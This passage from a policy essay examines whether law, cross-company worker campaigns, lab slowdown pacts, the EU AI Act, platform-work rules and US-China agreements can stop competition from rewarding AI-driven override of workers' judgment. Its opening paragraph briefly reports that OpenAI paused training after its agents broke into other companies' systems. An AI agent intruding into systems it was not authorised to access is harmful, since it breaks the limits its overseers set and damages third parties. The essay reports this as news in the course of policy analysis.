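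It's hard to know how much the letter contributed to the events of the following weeks. OpenAI had already paused some training because its agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Employees of rival companies then met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause, according to the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

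Nearly all of these offers depended on what competitors did. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese companies were close behind, and executives feared that an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law. A campaign with members in every laboratory addresses this problem better than a revolt in one laboratory, for the same reason that a union at both Alder and Birch is stronger than a union at Alder alone.

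Employees at one firm have found it hard to maintain limits that rivals can ignore. After thousands of employees protested in 2018, Google let a military AI contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. A year later, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to allow the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to keep to similar limits, while both companies were reportedly negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down.

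### Staged consent

Firms can get some of the benefits of consent by asking people's opinion and then ignoring it. Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham tested this in Indian garment factories just after a disappointing pay rise. They invited randomly chosen workers to rate their jobs and supervisors in an anonymous survey. Those workers were less likely to quit or miss work over the following months, and the effect was largest among the most disappointed. The survey gave them no power over their pay. If a survey alone can reduce turnover, evidence that "voice" reduces turnover is weak evidence that competition rewards sharing power.

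Scholars of regulation call a related practice symbolic compliance, in which an organisation sets up the visible structures that a law seems to require without changing much else. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that American employers responded to civil-rights law by creating grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Judges came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. A firm with AI managers could do the same by offering an appeals button that sends each case to a person who has thirty seconds to review it and never reverses a decision.

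Amazon has many channels for workers' opinions, and says it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of safety feedback in 2023 from one reporting system alone. But at its Staten Island warehouse, the first in the United States to unionise, workers say that managers refused to meet them about a safety plan they had drafted. *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* (Irizarry Aponte) reports that New York's labour department is investigating complaints about the site, while Amazon says it complies with the law. Amazon's account of acting on feedback is compatible with the workers' account, because a company can fix many small hazards, such as loose floor tiles, at its workers' request and still refuse to discuss the speed of the work.

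Outsiders could tell the difference by looking for decisions that a firm reversed, to its own disadvantage, because its members refused. In the OECD survey, managers at almost two-thirds of the firms using management software said their firm consults workers or their representatives about it. The number of firms that have withdrawn a tool as a result would reveal more.

### When the firm needs fewer people

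Workers' goodwill is worth less to a firm that employs fewer of them, but so is their obedience. In the earlier example, override left Birch $1,300 a year worse off per driver, so it loses $130,000 a year with 100 drivers and $13,000 with ten. Employing fewer drivers reduces the loss but doesn't turn it into a gain. Automation favors override only if it makes override more profitable for each remaining worker, perhaps because replacements need less training. It can also make each worker's goodwill more valuable. If ten people look after a system that moves a hundred trucks, each careless or resentful one can do more damage.

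Workers' position erodes fastest where it depends on their knowledge. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts find it worthwhile to write down what they know and so train the software that replaces them. Suppose Birch offers each of its twenty dispatchers $5,000 to explain their decisions to its software, and any five explanations are enough to train it. Each dispatcher can see that they will all lose their jobs to the software. But if five colleagues are going to accept anyway, refusing only loses her the $5,000. All twenty may consent, each for a good reason, and have much less to withhold the next time Birch wants something. AI researchers face a version of this problem too, since the systems they are building are meant to do AI research.

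## Can law and agreements between states change what competition rewards?

If Birch's dispatchers each sell their knowledge to train the software, they all end up worse off, although none could have prevented this alone. Firms can have the same problem. Alder might want to let its dispatchers refuse dangerous routes but stop allowing it because Birch has. A law that made every haulier respect such refusals would remove Birch's advantage, and the two firms would still compete on price and punctuality. The law would police competing firms much as honeybee workers police one another within a colony by eating each other's eggs.

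### The deterrence condition

A rule changes what competition rewards only if breaking it costs more, on average, than it gains:

q × F > g

Here q is the chance that the authorities catch and punish a firm that breaks the rule, F is the penalty, and g is the firm's gain from breaking it. Suppose override gains Birch 5% of its annual turnover, inspectors catch it half the time, and its ordinary annual profit is 4% of turnover.

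| Penalty | Cost if caught | Average cost | Net result for Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | 3% | 1.5% | +3.5% |
| Fine of 10% of turnover | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Fine of 3% and three years without a licence | 15% | 7.5% | −2.5% |

Override gains Birch 5%, so a 3% fine would leave it profitable even if inspectors caught Birch every time. For large firms, the EU AI Act also caps fines for most breaches of its rules on high-risk systems at 3%, or €15 million if that is more. Alder obeys the rule and forgoes the 5%, so a badly enforced law mainly handicaps the firms that obey it. Shutting Birch out of the market works better because Birch loses the business it broke the rule to win. European hauliers can already lose their operating licences for serious breaches of the limits on driving hours.

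Inspectors' mistakes also weaken deterrence. If they wrongly punish law-abiding firms with probability e, obeying the rule has a cost too, and the condition becomes:

(q − e) × F > g

If e is 10%, the fine must exceed 12.5% of turnover instead of 10%. Accuracy mattered in the same way in Lo and Zhao's model, where people had to tell helpful AI systems from unhelpful ones. Inspectors will rarely see a dispatcher lose the power to refuse, so they depend on staff to report it. Staff who fear dismissal may say nothing.

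A law can go years without changing what competition rewards, as happened in Spain. A 2021 Spanish law presumed that delivery riders were employees. Just Eat hired its riders and complained of unfair competition from Glovo, which kept treating most of its riders as self-employed. Glovo did not announce that it would employ its riders until December 2024, after fines of more than €200 million and shortly before its co-founder testified in a criminal investigation. It is hard to separate the effect of the fines from that of the investigation, but the fines alone had not changed Glovo's practice for three years.

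### Laws on automated decisions

Several laws give people a part in automated decisions, but most of them have barely taken effect.

| Law | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data-protection law), Article 22 | Limits on important decisions made by software alone | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2027 for uses such as managing staff, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
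| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must decide whether to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app | Due in national law on 2 December 2026; four states met the deadline |
| California's SB 947 | No dismissal or discipline by software alone | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in 2027 |

Under exceptions to Article 22, a firm may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly agrees, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This makes it harder for a firm to avoid the article by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends.

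Article 14 of the AI Act requires the system to be designed so that whoever oversees it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Employers will have to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. But the overseer works for the employer. At Birch, the operations manager could do the job and approve every dismissal, and the drivers would have no more power to refuse than before.

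The Platform Work Directive goes further. Overseers must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Workers can ask for a review and must get a written answer within two weeks. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), platforms may not track off-duty workers or predict whether workers will join a union, and they must consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems. Birch's search for strike organisers would be illegal under these rules if Birch were a platform.

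Under the directive, people are also presumed to be employees if the platform directs and controls their work. The platform then has to prove otherwise, whatever status is written in their contract (Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers in the EU is wrongly classed as self-employed.

Only four EU countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Germany was one of eight that had not published a draft by late November.

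The European Commission can take governments to court when they miss a directive's deadline, but the penalties are small. In 2025, more than three years after the deadline for a directive on whistle-blowers, the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay, about 40 cents per resident. The deterrence condition applies to governments too, and a fine of that size is unlikely to make a government act sooner.

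California's law applies to ordinary employers. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that if a firm relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying records or other evidence. If the reviewer can't, the firm may not use the software's output. That article gives 1 July 2027 as the starting date, while National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January. In its example, software flags an employee as chronically absent and the reviewer finds that he was on protected leave. Lashone Brown's complaint against Amazon describes the same kind of mistake.

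The law is narrower than a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work. Newsom objected that the bill would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on firms using harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Lawmakers also dropped protection for gig workers (ITPro, 2026, *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*). The law's effect will depend largely on the word "primarily", since a firm can claim that the software's score was only one of several considerations.

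### What workers have gained

These laws mostly protect people from inaccurate decisions. If Birch's software recommends dismissing a driver because he refused to take the mountain road, a human reviewer can check the record, confirm that he refused and dismiss him. Birch would have complied with the Californian law on automated decisions, though it might have broken other laws.

American truck drivers have had a stronger right since 1982. A firm may not dismiss them for refusing to drive when driving would break a safety rule or when they reasonably fear serious injury. In January 2009 the brakes froze on Alphonse Maddin's trailer in Illinois, and the heater in his cab was broken. His employer, TransAm Trucking, told him to stay with the trailer. After hours in the cold he unhitched it and drove off to get warm, and the company dismissed him. The Labor Department ordered TransAm to reinstate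 him with back pay. An appeals court upheld the order in 2016, seven years after he lost his job, which is longer than most drivers can wait to learn whether the law protects them.

Drivers in Europe have used the GDPR mainly to get information. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal heard the cases of several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions, and a lower court later made the company pay €584,000 for not fully complying.

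Repeated offences suggest that the penalties are often too low. In 2021 Italy's data-protection authority fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €2.6 million, partly because riders had no proper way to contest automated decisions. In 2024 it fined the company another €5 million for similar failings that affected more than 35,000 riders.

German workers have something much closer to a veto. Since 1972 an employer has needed the agreement of its works council, which staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, an arbitration board decides. Fewer than one eligible workplace in ten has a council, although those that do tend to be large. In 2024 a Hamburg court also held that a council could not block a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there.

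Nobody yet knows how the newer laws will work. The most useful evidence would be how often human reviewers overrule the software. A rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers approve whatever it recommends. Some firms could test their own reviewers by planting known mistakes, which would help a regulator tell the difference.

### Do jurisdictions undercut one another?

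Governments compete for employers, which could lead them to weaken their rules until little protection is left. American textile mills are the standard case. In the early twentieth century, northern states restricted child labour and long hours, and mills in the South, with weaker rules, took a growing share of the business. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in goods made with child labour, but the Supreme Court struck the law down two years later. In 1938 a new law set national limits and a minimum wage, and excluded goods made in breach of them from the interstate market.

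Countries once solved a similar problem by agreement. White phosphorus made cheap matches but rotted the jaws of match workers, and a country that banned it alone risked losing its match industry. In 1906 seven European countries agreed to ban the manufacture, import and sale of these matches, and in 1912 the United States taxed them so heavily that production ended. A safer ingredient had been available since 1898, so the ban cost manufacturers fairly little. A ban on override would be much harder to agree on if override turned out to be very profitable.

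Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) tested whether 135 countries undercut one another's labour standards between 1985 and 2002. When other countries' standards fell, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The effect was stronger for labour practices than for labour laws, which suggests that governments compete more by failing to enforce rules than by repealing them. If human oversight followed the same pattern, the law would still require a person to review every decision, but no inspector would check what the reviewer does.

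The postponement of the AI Act partly fits the undercutting forecast. The duties for uses such as managing staff were due to start in August 2026 but were postponed by 16 months. The European Commission presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive, but the technical standards that firms need to comply were also late. The duties remain in the law, and we will know more if governments postpone them again. Britain has gone further. It kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in 2025 it changed the law to let software make most kinds of important decision without a human, as long as people can contest the decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

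Poland's draft law on platform work, by contrast, goes well beyond what the directive requires and would let labour inspectors start the process of reclassifying someone as an employee, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Spain and Belgium introduced a presumption of employment before the directive required one, as Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes. But Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warns that the Czech government could use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken protection in other jobs.

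Undercutting is also harder when the work has to be done in a particular place. A haulier delivering to Warsaw has to drive in Poland, so Poland can regulate drivers without losing the deliveries. Customer support and bookkeeping can move abroad, so rules that protect those workers are easier to undercut.

### Do large markets export their rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the EU often regulates the world without trying to. She calls this the Brussels effect. A company that needs the European market, and would find it expensive to make two versions of a product, applies Europe's rules everywhere. This describes chemicals and some software well, but firms can treat their workers differently in different countries. After losing in Britain's Supreme Court in 2021, Uber gave its 70,000 British drivers a minimum wage and holiday pay, but did not do the same for its American drivers.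 Birch could likewise leave a refusal button on in Kraków and switch it off in Dallas.

Governments copy one another's laws. China's 2021 data-protection law lets people refuse certain important decisions made by software alone. Brazil adopted much of the European rule on such decisions, including a right to have them reviewed, but in 2019 its president vetoed a clause requiring a human to do the reviewing.

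Trade can spread stronger standards as well as weaker ones. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash (2009) studied 90 developing countries and found that those exporting to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. The link with how employers treated workers in practice was weaker. Together with the evidence on undercutting, this suggests that trade spreads strong labour laws more readily than good treatment of workers.

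Slowness is a problem for all these laws. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in late 2021. The deadline came five years later, and most governments missed it. At the fastest growth rate considered earlier, a firm's methods could spread from a tenth of a trade to nine-tenths in less than five years.

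### Proposals to slow the AI laboratories

In his September 2026 essay calling for slower progress, Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, coordination between companies, and eventually cooperation between countries.

Antitrust law can obstruct coordination between companies, because it exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise laboratories on reducing the legal risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since firms allowed to discuss how fast to train models could also discuss prices, or agree not to hire one another's researchers, which would take away the researchers' leverage.

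Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research projects continued, when Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. He argued that only a law could achieve wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei wants in such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and measures to pace progress as a whole. OpenAI replied within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence.

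The speed limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, so that people have time to study the model first. These details appear in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on the partisan site Freedom Bunker that also collects criticism of the plan. According to the repost, Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October.

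If a law made every American laboratory wait, none would lose ground to another. They could still lose ground to Chinese laboratories, since Amodei says that American ones are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If each wait set American laboratories back a full 90 days per generation of models, and Chinese laboratories didn't wait, that lead would disappear after two to four generations. The setback would be smaller if laboratories could do other useful work while they waited, but the risk of losing the lead is why a national rule creates demand for an international one.

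The United States has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). In early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by the same date (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

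A company that breaks the accord faces almost no penalty except embarrassment, so F in the deterrence condition is close to zero. The auditors could still raise q by finding breaches that a later law might punish. But the accord is meant to keep AI systems under their makers' control, and it offers nothing to a driver or a citizen whom those systems manage.

### Agreements between the United States and China

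No regulator can punish a state for breaking an agreement the way it could revoke a company's licence. Other states can retaliate, but they have to detect the breach first.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes (2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

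In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent expected the agreement to have no effect on the two countries' competition in AI. Four days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

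As Bessent describes it, the agreement would let at least one person keep a veto, but that person could be a president or a general. It wouldn't protect a soldier who refuses an order. It would also be hard to verify, because a government can require human approval in peacetime and switch the requirement off when a war starts, and no foreign inspector would see the change.

Earlier arms agreements suggest how much verification matters. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that spies can watch. The limits largely held until Japan withdrew in the mid-1930s. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make such weapons. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much power as a city and satellites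 can see them. Two rivals could therefore police a limit on computing power more easily than a promise to keep people in charge.

### A world state

Some theorists think that states will eventually create the authority they lack. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that the world is heading for a single body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He attributes this to two forces. People and states struggle to make others recognise them as having a standing of their own. And without an authority above them, states develop ever more destructive weapons, which makes it more dangerous to deny recognition to anyone able to fight for it.

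Wendt describes five stages, each of which gives way because of a weakness:

1. In a system of states, any state may conquer any other.
2. In a society of states, they recognise one another's sovereignty but still go to war.
3. In a world society, they settle disputes peacefully, but nobody protects them from a state that doesn't.
4. Under collective security, all defend any member under attack, but each can still withdraw its help.
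5. In a world state, they can no longer withdraw.

Wendt guesses that a world state will form within 100 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date. Immanuel Kant expected a federation of republics that kept their sovereignty, and G. W. F. Hegel expected states that still fought wars. Wendt thinks neither foresaw how destructive war would become. But destructive weapons may also preserve separate states, since nuclear powers have avoided full-scale war with one another without a common government. Wendt accepts that events could block progress for long periods, which makes the theory hard to test.

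A world state could stop competition from rewarding override. In the 2004 paper that describes the mindless outsourcers, Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could reliably steer evolution away from such outcomes.

The same power could subordinate everyone. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, because freer neighbours have helped to undermine such regimes in the past. East Germans could flee to West Germany or compare their lives with those they saw on West German television. People under a world state would have nowhere to flee and no other country to compare with their own. Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, raises the same objection to Amodei's plan on a smaller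 scale, saying that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it.

Wendt thinks a world state could leave most decisions to its member states. He also argues that a world state that denied people recognition would face constant resistance, so it would have to grant recognition or collapse. But resistance works only if people can withhold something the state needs or make themselves hard to rule. If autonomous weapons and AI officials left people unable to do either, a despotic world state might be stable.

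States could instead create bodies with one narrow task. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in more than 180 countries, but it has no army and relies on governments to punish violations. Its members keep nearly all their power, including the power to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty that requires those inspections in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. To prevent that, the agency would have needed the power to overrule a government on its own territory, which would have given every other member reason to fear it.
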